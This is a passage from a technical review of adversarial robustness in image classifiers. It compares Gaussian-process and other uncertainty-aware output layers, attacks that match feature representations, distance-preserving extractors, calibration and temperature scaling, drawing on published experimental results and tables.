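The MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances are on different scales, because MNIST pixels ran from −1 to 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels from 0 to 1. The extra distance on CIFAR-10 is tiny, about a third of one brightness level per value when spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. For one picture of a deer, the attack needed a total distance of 0.04 on the ordinary network and 0.08 on the hybrid, and both changes were hard to see.

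In all 381 failures, the search missed an image that would have counted as a success. This attack accepts a perturbation of any size, and an image with a different label always exists for a network that recognises more than one digit. If the attack starts from a 3, for example, any 7 that the network reads correctly would do. The failures therefore don't show whether the nearest misclassified image was close or far away. The average extra distance excludes these cases.

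Gradient masking produced by the output rule alone could plausibly explain why the search failed. The attack works on logits, which a robustmax doesn't have, so Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the logit differences that would have given the same output probabilities under a softmax. Suppose the latent function for the correct class leads its rivals by six standard deviations. Its chance of being the highest is then within about a billionth of 1, and the converted difference stays almost exactly at its maximum of 9.1 whichever way the attacker moves. An attack that follows the slope of this difference therefore has almost nothing to guide it. Nobody has shown that this explains the 381 failures, but the team warned that it had used the attack's default settings without tuning them, and that a better version might succeed more often. An attacker could avoid the problem by working on the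 means of the latent functions instead of the probabilities.

The FGSM results on MNIST contain another sign of masking. Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network did more damage to the hybrid than examples computed on the hybrid itself. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transfer attack, so the hybrid's own gradient evidently gave the attack a poor direction. Bradshaw and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Moving away from one class under a linear head means moving towards another, but under an RBF kernel a single large step can end in empty space, where the model is less confident but still predicts the same label. If this is right, the one-step attack fails because the surface is curved, and an attack that recomputes its direction along the way might still reach the other class.

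Even under these transferred examples, the hybrid made fewer errors than the ordinary network with the same extractor design, and it did about as well as a deeper ordinary network. Its predictive entropy also rose towards the maximum as the perturbation grew, as advocates of uncertainty as a defence predict, but FGSM is not designed to prevent that rise.

### Error rates across models

The team also tested each model on the Carlini-Wagner examples built against the others. The MNIST error rates were:

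| Examples built on | Ordinary, small | Hybrid, small | Ordinary, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean test set) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary, small | 100% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Hybrid, small | 3.1% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary, deeper | 1.4% | 1.3% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples built against the ordinary network fooled the hybrid 1.2% of the time, and those built against the hybrid fooled the ordinary network 1.6% of the time.

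Almost none of these examples transferred between any two models, so the 0.9% error rate doesn't show that the Gaussian process resisted the attack. The deeper ordinary network, with a softmax head, had an error rate of only 0.3% on the same examples, and the small ordinary network had 1.4% on examples built against the deeper one. The likely reason is that the attack, at its default setting, stops just past the decision boundary, and a perturbation fitted so closely to one model's boundary can easily miss another's. On the examples that fooled the small ordinary network, the correct class still had a typical probability of about 49%. FGSM examples, which use cruder and larger perturbations, did transfer between the MNIST models.

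The comparison also can't separate the effect of the head from that of the features, because every model learned its own feature extractor, even where the layers had the same sizes. Two networks trained separately with identical softmax heads would also differ in their features. If an attack crafted against one model fails on another, the cause could be the new head, the new features or both. To isolate the head, the experiment would have to fix one extractor and change only the head.

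### "Transfer testing" on new datasets

Bradshaw and colleagues trained models on MNIST and tested them, without retraining, on digits from other sources. They used Semeion (1,593 digits written by 80 people), SVHN (26,032 photographs of house numbers) and 900 digits that one of the team drew by hand. In the paper's title, "transfer testing" refers to these tests and not to transfer attacks, since no one had perturbed the images to fool a model.

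The score was the log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A model that always gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 scores −2.3. A lower score means that the model made confident mistakes and did worse than uniform guessing.

| Model | Semeion accuracy | Semeion log likelihood | SVHN accuracy | SVHN log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
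| Ordinary, small | 24.9% | −9.61 | 30.4% | −4.69 |
| Hybrid, small | 32.0% | −2.84 | 27.6% | −2.15 |
| Ordinary, deeper | 45.0% | −4.84 | 37.1% | −2.84 |
| Hybrid, deeper | 31.7% | −3.46 | 23.2% | −2.60 |

None of the models classified these digits well, but the hybrids were far less confident in their mistakes. Part of the gap comes from the robustmax floor, since the small ordinary network's average on Semeion is lower than a hybrid can score on any single image. The floor doesn't explain the whole gap, because the small hybrid would have scored about −6.2 on Semeion instead of −2.84 if it had been fully confident in every mistake. Its confidence was therefore lower on much of the unfamiliar data. Three of the four hybrid scores were still below −2.3, and with the deeper extractor the hybrid lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy on each dataset.

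The hybrids weren't always less overconfident on familiar data either. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, the hybrid with $\beta$ fixed at 0.001 had a log likelihood of −1.61, worse than the ordinary network's −1.24, because it made too many confident mistakes. When $\beta$ was learned during training instead, it settled near 0.04 and the log likelihood improved to −1.09. The larger $\beta$ caps the model's confidence at about 96% for every image, regardless of how far the image lies from the training data, so it is a global correction much like temperature scaling.

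### Attacks designed for Gaussian processes

Grosse, Smith and several co-authors attacked Gaussian-process classifiers that worked directly on the inputs, without a feature extractor. This should favour the defence, because an extractor could map a strange input onto familiar features.

In *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017), they derived white-box attacks from the formula for the process itself. For two classes, the mean of the latent function is $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, with weights $\alpha = K^{-1}\mathbf{y}$. Its gradient is

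$$\nabla_x f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \frac{x_i - x}{\ell^2}\, k(x, x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the lengthscale, the distance over which similarity fades. Each training point thus pulls the input towards itself or pushes it away, more weakly the less similar the two are. The attacker can ignore the variance of the latent function at this stage, because in a two-class problem it cannot change the label. One version of the attack takes a single signed step, like FGSM. Another changes one feature at a time, always the one with the steepest gradient.

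Grosse and colleagues measured the latent mean and variance on clean test data, then refused any input for which either value fell outside the middle 95%. This rule worked quite well on a spam dataset, except against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Results were mixed for telling 1s from 9s, and poor for telling 3s from 8s and for malicious PDF files. The classifiers still labelled most of the attacked PDF files correctly, so low uncertainty did little harm. On 3s and 8s, many of the undetected inputs were misclassified. The team had not designed any of these attacks to get past the refusal rule.

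Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, built an attack with that purpose. It searches for high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples by solving

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x),$$

where the confidence is in the wrong class. A refusal rule based on either quantity would have to accept the result, unless it also refused the clean original. The attack changed the label in every case, although it often stopped at a confidence of about 0.948, just short of the target.

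Requiring adversarial examples to have low uncertainty as well as high confidence barely changed the size of the perturbations. On 3s and 8s, the average perturbation per feature was 0.029 with the confidence requirement alone and 0.030 with both. On 1s and 9s it was 0.053 in both cases, and on spam it rose from 0.006 to 0.008.

A Gaussian process with two training points, one from each class, shows how a confident mistake can have low uncertainty. With a lengthscale of 1, no noise, and the points a distance of 1 apart, the variance is zero at both points and only 0.03 halfway between them, so an attacker can move an input from one class to the other without the model ever becoming noticeably uncertain. If the points are 4 apart, the variance halfway is 0.96, and the model is nearly as uncertain there as it would be with no data. Uncertainty can therefore block an attack only if the gap between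 the classes is wide compared with the lengthscale, and even then only if the attacker's perturbation limit is too small to cross the gap.

The results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, may reflect such a gap. Trousers and ankle boots look nothing alike, and the attack needed an average perturbation of 0.194 per feature to turn one into the other, compared with 0.019 for sandals and sneakers. The attack minimises the perturbation but sets no fixed limit on its size, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean every change was small. Grosse and colleagues report that almost all the examples they displayed still resembled the originals.

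They also tested the examples on a Bayesian neural network that had not been used in the attack. This network was normally more confident when it was right, but on the new examples the pattern reversed, and it was often confident and certain when it was wrong. Carlini-Wagner examples computed on an ordinary network did not cause this reversal. An attacker who wants to deceive a probabilistic model may therefore do better by crafting the examples on another probabilistic model than on an ordinary network.

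Grosse and colleagues concluded that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. Their experiments were small, with two classes per task and only 750 training examples for the Gaussian process, and they don't show how a hybrid with a learned feature extractor would fare. But they refute the general claim that a Gaussian process must either classify an attacked input correctly or report high uncertainty, and the one tested received every pixel as input.

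### How curvature changes the weakness

The lengthscale directly controls the shape of a Gaussian process. A short lengthscale makes similarity fade quickly, so the output rises and falls steeply around each training point, while a long one gives a flatter surface. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, expected the flatter surface to be safer because an attacker has to move further along a gentle slope to change the output by the same amount. They trained classifiers at two lengthscales on eight two-class tasks, including malware and house numbers, and chose lengthscales that gave similar clean accuracy.

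The expectation held for only some attacks. Classifiers with a long lengthscale did better against carefully optimised attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ version, while those with a short lengthscale did better against one-step attacks that allowed larger perturbations. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in a longer version of the paper, explain the difference with a two-dimensional illustration. A long lengthscale extends high confidence into regions without any data, so a large step that overshoots the other class still gets a confident wrong label. A short lengthscale keeps confidence low in those regions but makes the boundary near the data irregular, and a carefully optimised attack can find a weak spot in it.

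All the attacks in this comparison were transfer attacks, computed on neural networks, linear models or a substitute Gaussian process. The results show that the ranking of two classifiers can flip with the choice of attack, but they don't measure either classifier's robust accuracy against a white-box attacker. Because rankings can flip, results from a single weak attack call for caution. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes* (Waegemans, 2021) found that a Gaussian process derived from an infinitely wide convolutional network was more robust than an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, but the attack was FGSM, which is weak.

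A short lengthscale also makes refusal more useful, because more of the input space counts as unknown, but it can make the classifier refuse many clean inputs. On Drebin, a dataset of Android apps and malware, the classifier with the short lengthscale was 94% accurate on clean test data when it had to answer every time. When it refused inputs that resembled no training example, it correctly answered only 54.4% of the clean test data. With the long lengthscale, refusal left accuracy at 94.8% and didn't help against attacks.

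Grosse and colleagues argue that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. They define a secure classifier as one that labels an input only if it lies within a fixed radius of a training point, and otherwise refuses. The radius is small enough that every input inside it truly belongs to that point's class. A Gaussian process behaves like this only if no two training points have any similarity to each other. The covariance matrix is then the identity, the training points have no joint influence on any prediction, and the model has learned nothing beyond a list of examples. Once training points influence each other, the process can label inputs outside the safe radius.

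The proof shows that any Gaussian process that has learned loses this particular kind of guarantee. The paper's summary goes further and says that any such process is vulnerable. But generalising means labelling points outside the safe radius, and those labels may well be correct. Other guarantees remain possible, including proved bounds on how far a Gaussian process's output can move for a given limit on the input perturbation.

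### Bayesian last layers and SNGP

Most later work on probabilistic heads was on versions that are computationally practical for large networks. The simplest is a Bayesian last layer, another name for the Bayesian linear head. It is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma$, the scores at feature vectors $h$ and $h'$ have covariance $h^\top \Sigma\, h'$.

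Bradshaw and colleagues tried a linear kernel in their first MNIST comparison. Its error rate was similar to the RBF kernel's but its log likelihood was worse, so they used only the RBF kernel afterwards and never attacked the linear version. The two kernels behave very differently far from the data. An RBF head's confidence falls back towards one half, whereas a linear kernel, which is equivalent to a Bayesian last layer, moderates overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Suppose a Bayesian last layer gives an input a logit with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, for a confidence of about 0.84. If the feature vector grows longer in the same direction, the mean and standard deviation grow in proportion, and the confidence rises towards 0.98. An ordinary head's confidence would start at 0.88 and approach 1.

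The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, gets RBF behaviour out of a Bayesian last layer. It first passes the features through $D$ fixed random cosines:

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh + b),$$

where the entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform one between 0 and $2\pi$. The product $\Phi(h)^\top\Phi(h')$ then approximates the RBF similarity between $h$ and $h'$. With 1,024 cosines, the typical error for distant points is about 0.03. The logit for class $k$ is $\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, and only $\beta_k$ has a distribution. Its Laplace approximation is the one for the Bayesian linear head, with $\Phi(h_i)$ in place of $h_i$, so the network needs only one pass per prediction. Liu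 and colleagues stress that their aim was a simple way to make uncertainty depend on distance, not a more exact Gaussian process.

SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, which ensures the two distance bounds given earlier by limiting how much the weights of each residual block can stretch a vector. Bradshaw's hybrid had no such constraint, so its extractor could map different inputs to the same features, and the head could not then separate them.

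Liu, Lin and colleagues derive the need for distance awareness from a game between the model and nature. Nature chooses how labels behave outside the training domain, in the way that is worst for the model, and the model's best reply is

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x, \text{in})\,P(\text{in}|x) + p_{\text{uniform}}(y)\,P(\text{out}|x).$$

The model should keep its own prediction when $P(\text{in}|x)$, the probability that the input is familiar, is high, and spread its probability evenly across the classes when it is low. The worst-case opponent in this game controls only the labels. An attacker on an image classifier controls the input, and the formula gives no protection against a perturbation that changes the predicted label while keeping $P(\text{in}|x)$ high.

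### DUQ and DUE

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, went back to radial-basis networks. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), stores one point per class in feature space, called a centroid. For class $c$ it computes

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is the centroid, $n$ its number of coordinates and $W_c$ a learned matrix. The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_c$, and that value also measures certainty. If an input is far from all the centroids, every $K_c$ is near zero, so the model can signal that no known class fits. The centroids follow a running average of the features in their class, which made training stable enough to match the accuracy of softmax networks.

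The choice of $\sigma$ makes this measure fall steeply with distance from the centroid. *probly* (2026), a library of uncertainty methods, implements DUQ with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 512 coordinates per centroid. A typical gap of 0.1 in each coordinate gives $K_c = 0.61$, a gap of 0.3 gives 0.011 and a gap of 1 gives about $10^{-22}$. Saturating gradients like these were one reason earlier researchers gave up on radial-basis networks. They could also mislead someone evaluating the defence, because an attack that follows the gradient of $K_c$ would hardly move when far from a centroid. An adaptive attack can instead use the squared distance inside the exponential, whether the goal is to change the label or the uncertainty.

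To keep the extractor from merging inputs, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\left\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\right\|^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty applies when the output is either too sensitive or not sensitive enough to the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found the penalty on low sensitivity essential. With a penalty on high sensitivity alone, the model was confident in the wrong places even on two-dimensional data. Earlier work on adversarial robustness had pushed gradients towards zero, so the goals of robustness and reliable uncertainty conflict here. The penalty also constrains sensitivity only in the direction of the gradient at each input. The team describes its explanation of why the penalty prevents merging as speculative, and notes that merging remains mathematically possible.

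They also give an example in which no setting is right for every purpose. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of one measurement $x_1$, and a second measurement $x_2$ normally lies within a few units of zero. A new case has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$. If $x_2$ is a medical reading, the model should raise an alarm, but if $x_2$ is irrelevant, the model should ignore it. The labels don't show which is true, and an extractor trained only for accuracy can discard $x_2$.

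Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), from *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), is the closest successor to the 2017 hybrid. It uses inducing points and end-to-end training, as Bradshaw's team did, and limits how much the feature extractor can stretch or shrink distances between inputs, as SNGP does. With this constraint, the network can be trained without first pretraining it with a softmax head.

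Researchers have mostly evaluated these heads as detectors of out-of-distribution data. A standard test is to train a model on CIFAR-10 and check whether it is less certain about house numbers from SVHN. DUE did better on this test than the other single-pass methods it was compared with. House numbers are in one respect easier to detect than an attack, because nobody chose them by looking at the model's uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg relay a warning that even for detecting out-of-distribution data, the uncertainty estimates are sensitive to the architecture and to training choices.

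White-box tests of whether Gaussian-process output layers keep the right label are hard to find, and there may be none from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a master's thesis, *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation* (Manunza, 2021), which used PGD to attack a DUE model trained only on clean data from a two-dimensional toy problem. Some attacked points ended up in empty regions, where the model was uncertain, but others crossed the decision boundary into the other class. The attack budget was large for such a small problem, so the result shows that PGD can work on DUE but doesn't measure how robust DUE is on images.

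For CIFAR-10, Manunza trained the DUE models adversarially, either on PGD examples or on perturbations that maximise the model's uncertainty, and tested them with 50-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The PGD-trained models were more stable with spectral normalisation. Without it, their robust accuracy reached a higher peak but then declined. Training on uncertainty-maximising perturbations, by contrast, went more smoothly without spectral normalisation. All of these models were trained adversarially, and the thesis does not compare them with a softmax network trained the same way, so the results do not show how much robustness, if any, comes from the Gaussian-process head.

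## The case that no output layer can repair its features

A Gaussian-process head measures how similar an input is to the training data, but only after the feature extractor has processed that input. The case against probabilistic heads starts from this order of events. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat, $x + \delta$, and an honest photograph of a dog, $z$, have the same feature vector. Then for any head $g$ on the extractor $h$,

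$$h(x+\delta) = h(z) \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x+\delta)) = g(h(z)).$$

If an attacked cat image has the same features as an unmodified dog image, the output layer gives both the same class probabilities, variance and predictive entropy. This holds for softmax, Bayesian linear and Gaussian-process heads, and for any detector that uses only those features. A refusal rule based on these outputs therefore cannot reject the cat image without also rejecting the dog image.

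The argument also holds for nearly equal features, provided that a small change in the features changes the head's output only slightly. Its strength therefore depends on how close an attacker can bring an image's features to those of another class within the perturbation budget. It doesn't apply directly to a Bayesian neural network, because each network drawn from the posterior has its own extractor, and two images with the same features under one extractor may have different features under another.

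### A head with two training points

Take the earlier Gaussian process with two training points 4 apart, a lengthscale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and no noise, and use it as a head on a single feature. The training points are a cat at 0, with target 1, and a dog at 4, with target −1. The attacker starts with the cat and moves its feature towards the dog's:

| Feature of the attacked image | Mean | Variance |
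|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3.5 | −0.88 | 0.22 |
| 3.9 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

At 3.9, the head labels the image a dog with a variance of about 0.01, so any usable threshold accepts it. The variance is high enough to serve as a clear warning only if the attack stops about halfway.

The head does make the attack harder. Suppose it rejects any input whose variance exceeds 0.2, which happens when the feature is more than 0.47 from the nearest training feature. The attacker has to move the feature by just over 2 to change the label, but by 3.53, about three quarters further, to also have the input accepted. The same threshold rejects every unperturbed dog input whose feature lies more than 0.47 from 4, so the defender can't tighten it much if those features vary.

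### How closely attacks match another image's features

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tried to produce such matches. Their attack alters a source image to minimise the distance between its features at a chosen layer and those of a guide image from another class, without using class labels. It changes no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255. On 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the network never gave the attacked image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label.

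The attacked features didn't look unusual either. They were often the guide's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than features of natural images in that class were to their own nearest neighbours. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a local linear model to features around the guide, and the attacked features were about as plausible under it as those of nearby natural images. An output layer that uses distance to detect unfamiliar inputs therefore has little basis for flagging these images. The match was specific to one extractor, though. Other networks misclassified about half of the attacked images but usually didn't give them the guide's label.

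A count of equations and unknowns suggests why matching is so easy. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, attacked a medical network that turns an image of 442,368 pixel values into 384 features. For small changes, the features respond roughly linearly,

$$h(x+\delta) \approx h(x) + J\delta,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Matching a target therefore means solving about 384 equations in 442,368 unknowns. There are usually many solutions, and the attacker needs only one that fits the budget. Shams and colleagues searched by gradient descent, clipping each pixel's change to 0.02. On photographs of the retina graded for diabetic eye disease, accuracy fell from 81.3% to about 5% or 6%, and raising the limit to 0.10 made almost no difference.

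These matches were close but not exact. The attacked features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the target's features and 0.34 to the original image's. A similarity of 0.84 is an angle of about 33 degrees, which a distance-aware head might detect if unmodified images of the target class are separated by much smaller angles. Shams and colleagues didn't test such a head. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) gives similar examples for ImageBind, a model that maps images and text into a shared feature space. Copies of a parachute photograph, altered to match the average features of classes such as tench and chain saw, still looked like a parachute, but the model misclassified all of them.

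Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that an ordinary attack, which aims only at the label, usually moves an image's features well past the uncertain region between classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for so long that the features of each class gathered tightly around the class average. With ten classes, those averages end up about 96 degrees apart, measured from the overall average. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the attacked features jumped to within a small angle of a wrong class's average. This happened even when the attack only pushed the image away from its correct label.

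The attacked features still differed from clean ones, as they varied in length and were more scattered. A Gaussian-process head responds to length as well as direction, so it could flag some of them. But PGD's objective didn't reward matching the lengths, and an attacker who faced such a head could add that to the objective. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini and Wagner's at its default setting, are the most likely to leave features between classes, and a high $\kappa$ removes that weakness.

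Both teams also found evidence that earlier layers retain information about the original image. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the network's internal activity, reconstructions from lower layers were closer to the source and those from higher layers were closer to the guide. Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class average in an early layer of an ordinary network, and got about 40% right. The simple form of the collision argument therefore doesn't apply to a detector that reads several layers or the pixels themselves. But the attacks in Su's experiment targeted the network's final output, not the early layers, so the 40% result is weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it. Sabour and colleagues could also match lower layers, although they needed larger perturbations.

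After adversarial training, Su and colleagues' networks mapped clean and attacked training images to features near the same class averages, and choosing the nearest average was a fairly robust way to classify them. The output layer didn't need to estimate uncertainty once the feature extractor kept attacked images near their own class.

### The reply from distance-preserving extractors

Advocates of distance-aware heads can answer that the extractor can be built to prevent such matches. SNGP and DUE are designed to satisfy the two distance bounds given earlier, and the lower bound, with constant $L_1$, rules out exact collisions. Under this bound, if the attacked cat image is 10 units from the unmodified dog image in pixel space, their features must differ by at least $10L_1$.

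Without a constraint on the feature extractor, a Gaussian-process head can make the problem worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* shows that training the head and the extractor together pushes far-away inputs onto the features of training points. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, saw the effect in a two-dimensional regression problem, using a cluster of points that were far from the training data but not chosen to fool either model. A Gaussian process on unconstrained features was confident about the cluster, while SNGP assigned it high uncertainty.

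Against an attacker, most depends on the upper bound, with constant $L_2$. A budget of 8/255 allows each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values to change by 0.031. The attacked image can therefore move a Euclidean distance of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

and its features can move at most $1.74\,L_2$.

In a residual network, both constants depend on depth. If the correction $r(x)$ that each block adds to its input multiplies distances by at most $\alpha$, with $\alpha < 1$, then the whole block multiplies them by at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1+\alpha$. For $n$ blocks, this gives

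$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^n, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^n.$$

| $\alpha$ | Blocks | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Furthest the features can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 | 6.73 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.000001 | 3,325 | 5,782 |

These are worst cases, and a real network may stretch distances much less. But once the value in the last column is larger than the gap between classes, the bound no longer rules out an attack.

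In the example with training features at 0 and 4, three ranges of $L_2$ lead to different outcomes for a cat that starts at 0:

- Below 1.15, the feature can't reach the midpoint at 2, so no permitted attack changes the label.
- Between 1.15 and 2.03, the attacker can change the label but can't get within 0.47 of the dog, so the head refuses the image.
- Above 2.03, the bound permits a confident mistake.

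Uncertainty adds protection only in the middle range of $L_2$. When $L_2$ is below 1.15, an ordinary head with its boundary at 2 is just as safe, because the protection comes from the smoothness of the extractor. With ten blocks, an $L_2$ of 1.15 requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.014, and even 2.03 requires about 0.073. The exact figures depend on the gap between the classes, but with values of $\alpha$ this small, each block nearly copies its input.

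The formula for a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change a correct label, makes the role of smoothness explicit. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, use the standard version for a network whose logits move at most $L$ times as far as the input:

$$R = \frac{Z_y - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The numerator is the margin by which the correct class leads, and the $\sqrt{2}$ appears because an attack can lower one logit while raising another. The formula includes neither the variance nor the predictive entropy. Liu and colleagues also link adversarial robustness to the upper bound.

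Neither bound is easy to guarantee in practice. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most work on these methods gets better results with an $\alpha$ above 1. The lower bound is then no longer guaranteed, since a correction of $r(x) = -x$ would send every input to zero. The same paper points out that reducing the resolution inside a network merges images that differ only in fine detail. More generally, no continuous function can turn 3,072 pixel values into 25 features without giving some different inputs the same features. A lower bound might still hold among natural images, but an attacked image doesn't have to be natural.

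*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that these constraints assume one fixed measure of distance, which is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance, but by that measure a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel can be further from the original than an attacked copy is.

Smoothness also has drawbacks. Nemani and colleagues note that a very small limit prevents the extractor from learning complex functions, and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that it increases feature collapse, because the outputs of a very smooth function cluster around their average. That argument assumes inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which photographs don't follow. Smoothness can also reduce accuracy. Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network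 with $L = 1$ classified 63% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% for an ordinary network.

### Calibration is an average over unattacked data

Calibration doesn't avoid the problem with the features, because the attacker's inputs don't count towards it. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong on every attacked input, as a small example shows. Each input has two measurements. In natural data, $x_1$ is either 1 or −1 and its sign matches the label 90% of the time, while $x_2$ is always 0. A model uses the score

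$$2.2\,x_1 + 100\,x_2,$$

which it converts to a probability in the usual way. On natural data its confidence is always 90% and it is right 90% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. Now an attacker may change $x_2$ by up to 0.05. For every input that the model gets right, this moves the score by 5 towards the wrong class, and the model becomes 94% confident in that class. The remaining 10% were wrong already. Robust accuracy is zero, and the calibration error on natural data is still zero.

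Chiron and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 show a similar separation in real networks. They attacked with AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, and didn't recalibrate any model after training:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% |
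| Smoothness limit $L = 1$ | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% |
| LiST, larger training margin | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% |

Focal loss reduces overconfidence by giving less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. It improved calibration but left the network with almost no robustness. Adversarial training gave the highest robust accuracy but worse calibration than ordinary training. Among the three models with a calibration error below 2%, robust accuracy ranged from 0.1% to 53%.

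LiST uses calibration indirectly to choose a robust model. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature that would best calibrate the network and divides the smoothness limit $L$ by that temperature, so an overconfident network gets a tighter limit. The process settles at an $L$ of about 35, where no further correction is needed. The robustness comes from training under the limit, and calibration only helps to choose that limit. The last row of the table shows that a larger training margin can raise robust accuracy by another ten percentage points with little effect on calibration.

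Calibration on the attacked inputs themselves is a much stronger requirement. With ten classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 10%, so a model that is wrong on every attacked input can't meet it. But a model that gave every class 10% and was right one time in ten would meet it, so even this requirement doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that attacks can badly damage calibration, and derives bounds on the damage within a perturbation budget.

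### Temperature scaling cannot change a label

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes, so any adversarial example that fooled the model before scaling still fools it afterward. Dividing logits of 3, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 4 lowers the top class's probability from 84% to 48%, but the model still predicts that class. Chiron and colleagues show that the certified radius doesn't change either, because scaling divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant $L$ by the temperature.

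Changing the temperature can make a refusal rule stricter or more lenient. With two classes, though, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, so moving the threshold on the unscaled model would refuse exactly the same inputs. With more classes, temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, but it still uses only the logits. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a model calibrated after training can remain confidently wrong when the data change.

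Changing a classifier's temperature after training can't alter its decisions, so any robustness gained this way must come from the attack's failure to find adversarial examples. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this by giving a classifier of film reviews an extreme temperature that pushed its average confidence to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%, but accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. TextFooler uses changes in the model's probabilities to guide its search, and the extreme temperature had made those changes tiny. When the attacker chose a better temperature for the search, the gain almost disappeared.

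The same illusion can arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that normalising gradients during training, a step in one published defence, made models extremely overconfident. Adding this step to a standard form of adversarial training raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 19.9% to 58.0%, but much of the gain was illusory. They recommend that every robustness evaluation include a search over temperatures.

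Changing the temperature during training is a different intervention, because it affects the updates to all the weights, including the extractor's. Raina and colleagues report that a higher training temperature gave their text classifiers some genuine robustness to unseen attacks. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, obtained a far more dramatic result on images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then evaluated and attacked all of them at a temperature of 1, with a budget of 8/255:

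| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

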